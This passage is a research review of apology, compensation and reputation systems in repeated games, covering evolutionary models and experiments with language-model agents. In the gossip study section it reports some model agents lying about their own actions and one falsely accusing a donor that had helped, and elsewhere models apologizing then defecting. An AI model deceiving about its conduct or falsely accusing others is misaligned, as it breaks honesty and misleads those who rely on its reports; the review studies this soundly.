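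Agreements also made larger apologies worthwhile. Raising the payment helped apologizers only up to a point, but with agreements that point was much higher and rose with the benefit of cooperation. COMA remained the most common strategy when the researchers added TFT, generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) to the population, but defectors took over when COMA was absent.

In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (2015), Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues let agents choose how to behave after an agreement broke down. The most successful agents kept the agreement while it lasted and then usually defected for the rest of the game. This harsh response supported cooperation, but one accident could end a good relationship, so the researchers added an option to apologize with a payment.

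They found that the payment has to exceed the cost of cooperating. An agent that defects and pays avoids that cost, so it comes out ahead whenever the payment is smaller. In the simulations, apologizing worked best when the payment was between 1 point, the cost of cooperating, and 4 points, the penalty for breaking the agreement. Below 1 point, agents that defected and apologized in every round took over, and cooperation fell below its level in simulations without apologies.

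With the standard payoffs, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points, so the payment would have to be above 2. The signaling example needed 4 points to separate the two kinds of partner because the exploiter's only alternative was mutual defection, at 1 point a round. Under an agreement, a would-be defector can still earn 3 by cooperating, so a smaller payment is enough to deter it.

Both models assume that someone collects the penalty from an agent that refuses to pay. Two software agents could arrange this by leaving deposits with a third party beforehand. Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues relate this research to the design of autonomous online systems.

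A smaller payment may be enough if fake apologies sometimes fail. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) models agents that stop cooperating for good after a defection unless they receive an apology they believe. Each apology deducts points from the agent that makes it. An honest agent apologizes once and returns to a long period of cooperation, while a faker loses points again after every defection. Honest apologies always succeed, and fake ones succeed with a fixed probability. Defecting against a cooperator gains 1 point. When fakes succeeded 95% of the time, honest apologizers were most likely to take over with a deduction of 0.4 points, among the values tested. At 90%, the best deduction was 0.2. When fakes succeeded less often than that, any deduction made honest apologizers less likely to spread. A data supplier could make its apology harder to fake by attaching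 a delivery log that its client can check.

### How people respond to costly apologies

Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested their theory on Japanese students. In one experiment, 42 students learned that a partner had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and given them 200. Every student then received the same handwritten apology. Half believed it had been free to send, and half believed the partner had paid 500 yen to send it, none of which went to the student. Students who believed the partner had paid rated the apology as more sincere, by about 1.1 standard deviations. Seven of the 21 who believed the apology was free sent back a complaint, compared with one of the other 21.

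In another experiment, students read about a person who had either spent an hour waiting to apologize or lost an hour to a train accident. They rated the apology's sincerity at 4.7 out of 5 in the first case and 3.4 in the second. Hardship therefore made the apology seem more sincere only if the offender accepted it in order to apologize.

The students in these experiments risked nothing by cooperating again. *When Talk Is Not Cheap* (Bottom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating again was risky. Apologies and simple explanations helped restore cooperation somewhat, but tangible amends helped significantly more.

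Field experiments have produced conflicting results on whether money works better than an apology. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2022) studied 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. Money worked better than words, and some apologies backfired. But *Neural Correlates of Receiving an Apology and Active Forgiveness* describes a field experiment by Abeler and colleagues in which customers of an online store forgave nearly twice as often after an apology as after a payment alone. It also reports that apologies help when the offender's intention is unclear but can do harm when the offense was obviously deliberate.

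### Apologies between language models

*From Apology to Action*, from November 2026, examined whether language models cooperate after apologizing. It tested Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each paired with a copy of itself. As in the experiment by Pal and colleagues, the researchers set the outcome of the previous round. Each agent then decided whether to apologize, wrote a message of up to 30 words and chose a reason from a list. After seeing each other's messages and reasons, both agents chose a move, and the trial ended.

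The study produced 8,640 game records. In 480 of them the agents knew only the latest outcome, and in 7,680 they also knew the outcome before that and who had apologized for it. In the last 480 they could also pay compensation. Payoffs were penalties, with three different sets of values. In one set, taking turns exploiting each other was as good for the pair as steady cooperation, so defecting there isn't always a sign of bad faith.

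GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. Claude was less consistent. When it knew what had happened in the earlier round, it apologized for its own defection about 70% of the time if both agents had apologized before, but only 23% of the time if only Claude had. Mistral apologized nearly every time its partner had exploited it.

The table shows how often each side cooperated after an apology, combining the records with and without the earlier round.

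| Model | Apologizer, after it alone defected | Its partner | Apologizer, after both defected | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always cooperated after apologizing for their own defection, but their partners often defected. A contrite agent and a partner that retaliates once would make the same moves, and cooperation would resume a round later. Each trial ended after one move, so the study can't show whether cooperation would have resumed.

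Claude's apologies gave some indication of what it would do next. After defecting alone, Claude cooperated 73% of the time if it apologized and 41% if it didn't. Its partner cooperated 76% of the time if Claude apologized and 46% if it didn't. But when the partner had exploited Claude, Claude cooperated less often if it apologized (48%) than if it didn't (68%).

Mistral often defected after apologizing. It cooperated only 20% of the time after apologizing to a partner that had exploited it. After mutual defection, it cooperated 49% of the time if it apologized and 94% if it didn't.

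None of these comparisons shows what an apology causes, because the models chose when to apologize. Claude may have apologized more often when it was already likely to cooperate. For instance, earlier apologies by both sides could make both apologizing and cooperating more likely. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized so regularly after defecting that there are almost no defections without an apology to use as a comparison. To measure the effect on the partner, researchers would have to add or remove apologies at random.

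The reasons models gave were no better a guide to whether both agents would cooperate next. When Claude had defected alone and chose "repair trust" as its reason, both agents cooperated next in about 74% of cases. When Mistral did the same, both cooperated in about 23% of cases and both defected in 49%.

Some of the gap between words and actions may come from confusion about the option labels. The prompts called defection Option A, and Claude sometimes proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing it. An injured agent that reads such a message should check which action the sender is proposing.

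### When the models could pay

In the compensation experiment, an agent that apologized could take over some of its partner's penalty. Each model faced each outcome 30 times. No model took over any penalty when it had cooperated in the previous round. The next table covers the cases where the model alone had defected, which left it with no penalty and its partner with 10 penalty points. The last three columns include only the cases where the model took over some of those points.

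| Model | Times it paid | Average payment | It cooperated next | Its partner cooperated next | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Gemini offers the most useful comparison. It cooperated after all 30 apologies, whether it paid or not. Its partner cooperated in all eight cases with a payment but in only four of the 22 without one. This suggests that the payment, which on average split the penalty equally, persuaded the partner to cooperate. But Gemini chose when to pay, so something else about those eight cases may explain the partner's cooperation.

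With Claude, both agents cooperated less often after a payment (21%) than after an apology without one (56%). Mistral always paid after defecting alone, but its partner cooperated in only one of 30 trials. Mistral was the only model to pay after mutual defection. It paid 2 points on average, and both agents defected again in 21 of 30 cases.

These results are a problem for signaling theory, because Mistral paid an average of 3.5 points to apologize and then defected in 40% of cases. Defecting against a cooperator saved only 2 points under two of the three sets of penalties. The theory assumes that an agent weighs the cost of its apology against what it plans to do next. The researchers asked for the apology and the next move in separate prompts, and a model may not connect the two decisions. The payments also had no effect on any later score, so they may have influenced the models less than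 a real loss would.

In the same experiment, each model had 60 cases in which one agent had exploited the other. The exploited agent defected next in 59 of these cases for Mistral, 39 for Gemini, 28 for Claude and 2 for GPT-5.5. An apology's success may therefore depend more on which model receives it than on what the sender offers.

### A concession without words

An agent can also make amends through its next move. In the production game described earlier, from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Gemini ran one of the two firms. It retaliated when the experimenters raised the other firm's output, and it went back to cooperating when they cut that output below the cooperative level. The researchers call this cut an apology, although the firms exchanged no messages.

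The size of the cut may have mattered. When its partner produces the cooperative 3.75 units, a firm earns 28.1 points by also producing 3.75. It gains 3.5 points by raising its output to 5.625, as in the betrayal, and loses 6.3 by cutting it to 2.5, as in the concession. The firm therefore loses more by conceding than it gains by betraying, as it should if the apology is to be credible. The concession also gives a cooperating partner back about two thirds of the points it would lose from the betrayal.

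This was a single demonstration with one model. The experimenters didn't test returning the firm to 3.75 units without the extra sacrifice, so the sacrifice may have been unnecessary. In another game in the same study, the prompt for cooperative play included instructions to match a cooperative partner and punish an exploitative one. If the prompt for this game was similar, Gemini may have been following instructions.

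### Which signals an injured agent can rely on

An apology in words is weak evidence of future cooperation unless the injured agent knows how its partner usually behaves after apologizing. GPT-5.5 almost always cooperated after sending an apology, but Mistral cooperated about half the time after sending the same message. If the apology includes an explanation the agent can check, such as a log of a failed delivery, the agent should give the log more weight than the expression of regret.

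A payment doesn't guarantee good behavior, but it protects the injured agent even if the partner defects again. Suppose the injured agent keeps cooperating while its partner defects in every round and pays 3 points each time. The injured agent still gets 3 points a round, as much as under steady cooperation, while the partner keeps only 2. As long as each payment arrives before the next round, the agent doesn't need to work out whether its partner is sincere. If a payment doesn't arrive, the agent has lost 1 point compared with defecting in that round, and it can then stop cooperating.

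If no payment is possible, the best available signal is a cooperative move that requires the partner to give something up, such as cooperating while it expects retaliation. One such move can still mislead, because a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating makes one every second round.

An agent that can set the compensation it demands should ask for more than the 2 points a defector gains, or for 3 if it wants to recover its whole loss. It shouldn't ask for more than it would offer after its own defection. When Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues let agents choose both amounts, those that demanded more than they offered always did badly. Two such agents can never offer each other enough, so their agreement ends at the first accidental defection.

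## Rules for restoring a shared reputation

An apology or a payment passes between two agents that expect to deal with each other again. In a large market, an agent may never meet its victim again, and its next partner will judge it by a record of how it treated others. In this form of cooperation, called indirect reciprocity, an agent earns help from strangers by helping other strangers who have good records. Whether a first offender can recover depends on how observers update its record.

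Most models use a one-sided version of the donation game. In each round, a random donor either helps a random recipient, with the usual cost c and benefit b, or refuses. Observers then label the donor good or bad. Unless stated otherwise, donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones.

### Four ways to label the same act

An assessment norm is a rule for assigning these labels. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compares four well-known norms. The table shows the label a donor gets under each.

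| Donor's act | Image scoring | Simple standing | Shunning | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helps a good recipient** | good | good | good | good |
| **Refuses a good recipient** | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| **Helps a bad recipient** | good | good | bad | bad |
| **Refuses a bad recipient** | bad | good | bad | good |

The new label depends only on the latest act, so one suitable act is enough to repair a bad label. Apologizing to the victim has no effect under any of the four norms.

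| Norm | Acts that turn a bad label good | Does refusing a bad agent harm one's own label? |
|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | helping anyone | yes |
| **Simple standing** | helping anyone, or refusing a bad agent | no |
| **Shunning** | helping a good agent | yes, and so does helping it |
| **Stern judging** | helping a good agent, or refusing a bad one | no |

The last column largely determines how well a norm copes with errors. Suppose everyone sees the same record, a share h of agents have good labels, and each new label is wrong with probability μ. Under simple standing and stern judging, a donor deserves a good label whether it helps a good recipient or refuses a bad one, so h settles at 1 − μ. Under image scoring and shunning, it deserves one only if the recipient is good, so h must satisfy

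h = h(1 − μ) + (1 − h)μ.

For any error rate between zero and one, the only solution is one half. Image scoring therefore has the same weakness under errors as tit-for-tat (TFT). If the only errors are donors accidentally failing to help, every label eventually turns bad.

Image scoring also gives agents a reason not to punish. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* shows that when a label depends only on the latest act and its recipient, a good label is worth exactly b, because it lasts until the agent's next turn as donor and the agent will be a recipient once on average before then. Under image scoring, an agent that gives up c to help a bad recipient gains a good label, which is worth more than c. Self-interested agents would therefore help everyone, and a bad label would no longer have any consequences. Under the other three norms, a donor gains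 nothing by helping a bad recipient.

Pires and colleagues simulated populations whose members could help everyone, nobody or only recipients with good reputations, and tended to copy the most successful strategy. When members shared one record of reputations, the error rate was 1%, and help was worth five times what the helper gave up, cooperation averaged about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning.

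### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for norms that also use the donor's previous label. They combined 256 such norms with 16 rules for when to help, giving 4,096 pairs. Only eight pairs, now known as the leading eight, kept cooperation high in the donation game and resisted every rare alternative rule for when to help.

Under all eight pairs, helping a good recipient earns a donor a good label, even if its label was bad, and refusing to help one earns it a bad label. A good donor also keeps its good label when it refuses to help a bad recipient, which rules out image scoring and shunning. The pairs differ in the remaining cases.

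| Norm | Good agent helps a bad one | Bad agent helps a bad one | Bad agent refuses a bad one | What a bad agent should do with a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L1, standing** | good | good | bad | help |
| **L2, consistent standing** | bad | good | bad | help |
| **L3, simple standing** | good | good | good | refuse |
| **L4** | good | bad | good | refuse |
| **L5** | bad | good | good | refuse |
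| **L6, stern judging** | bad | bad | good | refuse |
| **L7, staying** | good | bad | bad | refuse |
| **L8, judging** | bad | bad | bad | refuse |

L1 applies the same rule as contrite tit-for-tat (CTFT), except that observers assign the labels. Under L7 and L8, a bad agent can recover only by helping a good one. If one agent in ten is good, the bad agent will wait an average of ten turns as donor for that chance. Under L3 to L6, it can recover by refusing to help another bad agent, but it gives up nothing by refusing and shows no willingness to cooperate.

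Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* that when agents interact in pairs and share a record of reputations, even a population with mostly bad labels eventually recovers. An occasional error gives someone a good label, and others can then restore their own labels by helping that agent. Recovery is less certain in groups. They identified 128 combinations of norm and strategy that worked best in three-player games. In all of them, a good agent helps when both partners are good and refuses when exactly one is bad. But in 12 of the 128, good labels disappear almost completely if their share falls below a tipping point. In those 12, a bad agent whose partners are both bad stays bad whatever it does.

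In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) tested more than a million combinations of norm and strategy. The games they used included every prisoner's dilemma where steady cooperation is best for the pair. The combinations that best sustained cooperation gave good labels to all agents that acted as the strategy prescribed, and to no others. When labeling errors were very rare and agents always acted as intended, L2 was the only one of the leading eight that remained stable in every game.

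Under L2, two bad agents that meet should cooperate to make amends. With the standard payoffs, each then receives 3 points, regains its good label and can expect another 3 in the next round. An agent that defects instead receives 5 but stays bad, then receives 0 while it makes amends, so it earns 5 points over two rounds instead of 6.

Agents can also learn to cooperate under these norms. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn from their own rewards. If agents can nearly always see each other's labels, all eight strategies are stable when agents give the next round's rewards a weight above c/b relative to the current round's. In simulations that started with constant defection, agents could learn each of the eight.

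### One wrong entry in a private record

These results assume that everyone agrees on every label. If each agent keeps its own record, one mistake can spread. Suppose four agents use stern judging and think well of each other until agent 1 misreads an act by agent 2.

| Event | Agents that agent 1 considers bad | Agents that the others consider bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 misreads agent 2's help as a refusal** | 2 | none |
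| **Agent 3 helps agent 2** | 2 and 3 | none |
| **Agent 4 helps agent 3** | 2, 3 and 4 | none |
| **Agent 1 refuses to help agent 4** | 2, 3 and 4 | 1 |

Agent 1 thinks agent 3 helped a bad agent, so it marks agent 3 as bad, and then agent 4. When it refuses to help agent 4, the others see an unprovoked defection. The split is now permanent unless another error happens to repair it, because everything either side does confirms the other's opinion. *We both think you did wrong* (2023) describes the same process, in which disagreement about a recipient damages the donor's reputation.

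Simple standing would have stopped the mistake from spreading this way, because under that rule helping a bad agent earns a good label. Agent 1 would also have corrected its opinion of agent 2 the next time it saw agent 2 help someone.

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) examined all eight norms with private records. Populations always recover from a single disagreement under L1, L2, L3 and L5, but can split permanently under the other four. The researchers then simulated populations in which observers missed 10% of acts and misread 5% of those they saw. For the first two columns of figures, a third of the agents followed the norm, a third always helped and a third always refused. For the last column, agents could switch between these strategies and tended to copy the more successful ones.

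| Norm | Followers' good opinions of each other | Followers' good opinions of constant defectors | Norm's long-run share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L1, standing** | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| **L2, consistent standing** | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| **L3, simple standing** | 90% | 31% | below 1% |
| **L4** | 87% | 31% | below 1% |
| **L5** | 65% | 42% | below 1% |
| **L6, stern judging** | 50% | 50% | 0% |
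| **L7, staying** | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| **L8, judging** | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Stern judging was the best of the four norms when agents shared a record, but without one it did no better than random labeling. Under the norm called judging, everyone eventually considered everyone else bad and refused to help. Consistent standing competed best against constant defection, but its followers often disagreed about each other, and cooperation rarely rose above 65%.

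Simple standing failed even though its followers thought well of each other. Under L3 to L6, players who always defect earn good labels by refusing to help each other, so these norms have trouble spreading where defectors are common. They may do better once established. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) cites a proof that simple standing can be stable when opinions are private and noisy, while stern judging cannot.

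Agents can reduce disagreement by sharing their opinions. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) models this and finds that as agents share more, the results approach those for a shared record. A marketplace could also reduce disagreement by keeping one record that all agents use, although every agent would then act on any mistakes in that record.

### Leniency and graded scores

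Generosity lets two agents recover from an error, and it might also help resolve private disagreements. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) tested two forms of it. An observer could occasionally give a good label where the norm called for a bad one, or a donor could occasionally help a recipient it considered bad.

Lenient labels made reputations less accurate. With 5% perception errors, excusing 5% of bad acts raised the rate at which L1 followers considered each other bad from 11.6% to 12.5%, and the rate at which they considered a constant defector good from 7.5% to 13.9%. An observer that privately excuses an offender will blame the next agent that refuses to help that offender. Lenient help did less damage because everyone could see it. It slightly improved followers' opinions of each other but gave defectors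 more to exploit. Neither form of leniency produced high cooperation in noisy conditions.

When observers excuse an offense privately, they come to disagree about the offender's reputation. A central record that applies the same pardon for everyone adds no new disagreement.

Graded scores worked much better. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), each observer keeps a score from −5 to 5 for every other agent. The score rises by 1 after an act the norm counts as good and falls by 1 after a bad one, and an agent with a score of zero or more is labelled good. An agent with a full score can defect once and drop to 4 without losing its good label. A newcomer that starts at zero and defects falls to −1 and is labelled bad, though one good act restores its good label.

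With these scores and a 5% error rate, L1, L2 and L7 each made up more than 80% of the population in the long run, and L8 made up almost 70%. Under L1, L2 and L7, cooperation stayed above 80% even with a 10% error rate. L3 to L6 still lost to constant defection. Schmid and colleagues conclude that a norm for private records should never reward a bad agent for refusing another bad agent.

A reputation scale with more grades protects good agents from mistakes, but it takes longer to expose a defector, which keeps receiving help in the meantime. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* similarly finds that when reputations respond weakly to new behavior, cooperation needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost.

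Scores that rise and fall by equal steps can also be exploited. An agent that alternates between refusing and helping good recipients moves between 5 and 4 and never loses its good label. It receives as much help as an honest agent but gives half as much. The simulations didn't test this strategy because they included only followers of the norm, constant helpers and constant defectors. A record keeper could prevent it by deducting more points for a bad act than it adds for a good one.

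### Counting good and bad acts

Another kind of score estimates how likely an agent is to behave well next time. The beta reputation score, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, is

(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2),

where "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad acts on record. An agent with no record scores 0.50, and one bad first act lowers this to 0.33. After g good acts, the score is (g + 1)/(g + 3), which reaches 0.90 when g is 17. An agent without the bad act needs only 8 good acts. At this threshold, each bad act takes nine good acts to offset, and at a threshold of 0.95 it takes 19.

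The formula doesn't determine which acts are bad. If the record keeper counts every refusal as bad, agents harm their own scores by refusing to deal with defectors, as happens under image scoring. The record keeper can avoid this by classifying acts under one of the leading eight norms before counting them.

A record keeper can also let old acts fade by multiplying their weights by a forgetting factor, such as 0.9, each round. Good acts fade as well as bad ones, so forgetting can leave a first offender with a slightly lower score. After one bad act followed by 17 good ones, the bad act's weight has fallen to 0.17, while the good acts have a combined weight of 8.33. The score is 9.33/10.50, or 0.89, compared with 0.90 without forgetting. With this factor, even a perfect record can't raise the score above 11/12, or about 0.92.

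Forgetting does help an agent that has behaved badly several times and then reformed. The table shows how many good acts an agent needs to reach 0.90 after starting with a run of bad ones.

| Bad acts at the start | Good acts needed, no forgetting | Good acts needed, factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 8 | 16 |
| **1** | 17 | 22 |
| **2** | 26 | 25 |
| **5** | 53 | 30 |
| **10** | 98 | 34 |

Forgetting also exposes a reliable agent that turns bad sooner. If an agent defects constantly after 100 good acts, its score falls below 0.50 after 7 defections with forgetting, but only after 101 without it. But a single accident also does more harm to an established agent. After 100 good acts, one bad act lowers the score to 0.98 without forgetting and to 0.83 with it, and from 0.83 the agent needs 16 good acts to get back to 0.90.

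Without the added 1 and 2, a fading average can pass the 0.92 ceiling and approach 1. But with a factor of 0.9, an agent still needs 22 good acts to reach 0.90 after a bad start. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of average among the ways its learning agents can summarize past ratings.

### Why cheap identities limit punishment

An agent with a bad record may abandon its identity and register a new one instead of repairing the record. This is known as whitewashing. Under the beta score, an agent whose first act was bad has a score of 0.33, while a new identity starts at 0.50. If new identities are free, any agent with more bad acts than good ones can raise its score by starting again.

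The possibility of whitewashing, or taking a new identity to escape a bad reputation, limits how harshly others can treat a first offender. Raising the penalty above the loss that newcomers face has no further effect, because the offender will start again instead. Suppose an offender must accept two rounds of retaliation to regain its good label, at a loss of 3 points each, but newcomers face only one such round. The offender will take a new identity and lose 3 points instead of 6.

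If newcomers face no penalty, an agent can defect in every round under a new name and earn 5 points each time. If each newcomer must first cooperate for one round while its partner defects, the same agent earns 0 and 5 in alternate rounds. It averages 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 it would earn by keeping its identity and cooperating. But honest newcomers must also go through that first round, in which each pair earns 5 points in total instead of the 6 it would earn if both cooperated.

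In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick call this arrangement paying dues. They prove that in a large population where agents can change identity and occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation. Distrust of newcomers is therefore a drawback of letting agents replace their identities freely.

An entry fee lets others trust newcomers from the start. With the standard payoffs, the fee must exceed 2 points for an agent to earn less by defecting under a new name each round than by cooperating. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee also keeps out honest agents that expect to earn little. They propose that an intermediary issue each participant a single free, irreplaceable identity for a given market. The participant can stay anonymous but cannot escape its record in that market by registering again.

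## Reputation among language-model agents and in online markets

A designer can choose among the norms in the previous section, but a language model that judges an agent's behavior applies whatever norm it learned in training. A first offender's chance of recovering its reputation then depends partly on which model judges it.

### How models judge help and refusal

Pires and colleagues tested 21 models released between 2023 and early 2025. In each prompt, they named a donor and a recipient, stated the model's earlier opinion of the recipient, described the donor helping or refusing to help, and asked whether the donor was good or bad. They varied the wording, the names and the kind of help to produce 43,200 prompts. The table shows how often ten of the models called the donor good.

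| Model | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good one | Helps a bad one | Refuses a bad one | Closest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% | stern judging |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 100% | 3% | 84% | 68% | simple standing |
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% | simple standing |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 100% | 15% | 100% | 62% | between simple standing and image scoring |
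| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% | image scoring |
| **Phi-3.5 Mini** | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% | image scoring |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% | between image scoring and shunning |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 100% | 3% | 62% | 70% | none |
| **Grok 2** | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% | none |
| **Llama 2 7B** | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% | none, approves almost everything |

The models' judgments were largely similar on how to treat good recipients and differed most on refusing bad ones. In most families, newer and larger models were more likely to excuse such refusals.

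Pires and colleagues then used each model's verdicts as the norm in the simulation described earlier. When members shared a single record, most models' norms led to cooperation in 50% to 75% of encounters, and Llama 3.3 70B's norm did best. When members kept separate records, cooperation under Llama's norm fell almost to zero, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm still sustained moderate cooperation. Haiku mostly ignored the recipient's reputation, so observers who disagreed about a recipient could still agree about the donor.

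The ratings also show whether self-interested agents would punish anyone. As explained earlier, a good label on a shared record is worth b, the benefit of being helped once. Under GPT-4o's norm, helping a bad recipient instead of refusing raises the chance of a good label by 31 percentage points. If b is 5c, that increase is worth about 1.6c, which exceeds the cost of helping, c, so agents would help bad recipients too, as they would under image scoring. At this ratio, the norms of only three of the 21 models (Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gave agents a reason both to help good recipients and to refuse bad ones.

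An offender could easily repair its label under most of these norms, because one act of help to a good recipient almost always earned approval. But the prompts never mentioned the donor's own past, so they can't show whether a model would hold an earlier defection against an agent that now behaves well.

Models' verdicts also depended on details irrelevant to a fair judgment. Changing the gender or apparent region of the names shifted average approval by up to almost 10%. The description of the situation had a larger effect. Models were almost 40% less likely to excuse refusing a bad recipient when the prompt described a specific need and what the donor would give up to meet it than when it described help only vaguely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to judge, especially when the donor had refused, and the researchers excluded those answers from its ratings.

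Asking a model to promote cooperation can backfire. When the researchers told Gemini 1.5 Pro that its verdict could influence others and that the goal was to maximize cooperation, its approval of helping bad recipients rose from 62% to 87%, and of refusing them fell from 70% to 44%. This moved it toward image scoring, which sustains less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging when agents share a record. Llama 3.1 8B's approval of helping a good recipient fell from 85% to 2% when the researchers added a different sentence, asking it to imagine everyone judging as it did.

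### Judging an agent in a group

Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-player game. Each player could put 1 point into a pool, which grew and was shared equally. Unlike the earlier prompts, these prompts gave the reputations of the player being judged and its two partners. The researchers asked about each combination 50 times and called the two actions X and Y to avoid loaded words.

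With only this basic information, both models approved of almost all contributions and disapproved of almost all refusals, much as image scoring does. A second version of the prompt added a summary of what the leading eight norms have in common. A third added that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and that withholding help could be acceptable. Both additions made the models more likely to approve of refusals when both partners were bad. But they approved of a good player refusing to help a bad one in only a minority of cases. The 128 most successful combinations that Wei and colleagues found all require approval of such refusals, so the researchers consider the models too forgiving to prevent exploitation. They didn't simulate how much cooperation the models' own norms would produce.

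The prompt's wording may explain some of this leniency toward contributors and harshness toward refusers. It described contributing as voluntarily shouldering a burden for a shared outcome, and refusing as not enabling that outcome. The question was also whether the action was "acceptable", which is a lower bar than deserving a good reputation.

A judge that approves of nearly every contribution can help an agent recover. Under a few of the group norms described earlier, almost everyone can get stuck with a bad label. In the example that Wei and colleagues examined most closely, occasional undeserved approval helped the group escape this trap, which appeared only when observers mistakenly gave bad labels more than about 20 times as often as they mistakenly gave good ones.

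### Gossip between self-interested agents

In these studies, the models judged other people's behavior but had nothing at stake. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents points to lose. Nine copies of a model played a donation game in which an agent could give up 1 point to give another agent 5. They played 36 rounds and no two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from helping only through its reputation. In the prompt, the researchers told each agent to maximize its own long-term points and described the game as endless.

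After each round, the recipient chose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and wrote a public message of fewer than 150 words about the donor. The message stayed in a permanent log, which a donor read along with its own record of past rounds before deciding whether to help. The prompt included a warning to donors that these messages might affect how others treated them later.

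The table gives the share of rounds in which the donor helped. In the third condition, recipients could send only a 1 for approval or a 0 for disapproval, and all agents knew what these meant. In the fourth, recipients wrote full messages, and donors could also publish their own accounts of what they had done.

| Model | No gossip | Written gossip | Signals of 1 or 0 | Gossip plus donor's account |
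|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning** | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat** | 0% | 94% | 100% | 73% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% | 81% | 15% |
| **Kimi K2** | 0% | 73% | 56% | 22% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 0% | 69% | 36% | 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% | 47% | 71% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model. The figures for the less cooperative models are imprecise, because each comes from five runs and some have standard errors above 20 percentage points. When the prompt said the game would end after 36 rounds, only GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick still cooperated often. The other models seem to have cooperated less because a reputation is worthless in the last round.

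Four of the eight models in the table did at least as well with ones and zeros as with written gossip. Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that a simple signal can't replace written gossip holds only for the four models in the lower half. A shared understanding of the signal mattered more than whether the gossip was written out. When the agents weren't told what 1 and 0 meant, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 99% to 20%.

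Written messages also let agents spread false accusations. In one example, a Qwen3 agent received help from a donor called Jack, reported that he had defected, and advised others to refuse him until he showed "a willingness to reciprocate". Jack would have had to repair his reputation even though he had cooperated. Letting donors answer such messages might not solve the problem, because donors also lied about what they had done. Llama 4 Maverick donors described their action truthfully only 15% of the time, and Qwen3 donors 36%. The more cooperative models were almost always honest.

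The experiment had no agent that defected and then reformed. Its bad actors were a lone agent and a pair, all of which always defected. The pair also praised each other and accused everyone else. The other agents gradually stopped helping the lone defector, and with most models they also outscored the pair. This shows that agents can use gossip to exclude a persistent defector, but not that they would use it to readmit a reformed one. Each agent was a donor only four times in the main game, so a reformed defector would have had little time to rebuild its reputation.

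Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can support cooperation using a rule that allows no recovery. Agents permanently refuse to help anyone whom a recipient has reported for defecting. If one report in a hundred falsely accused a helpful donor, about 63% of honest agents would be shut out by their hundredth turn as donor. Taken literally, the rule also shares a flaw with image scoring, because an agent that refused to help a reported defector would be shut out too if the recipient honestly reported the refusal. A written message could explain that the refusal was justified, but in this system only the refused recipient can write it.

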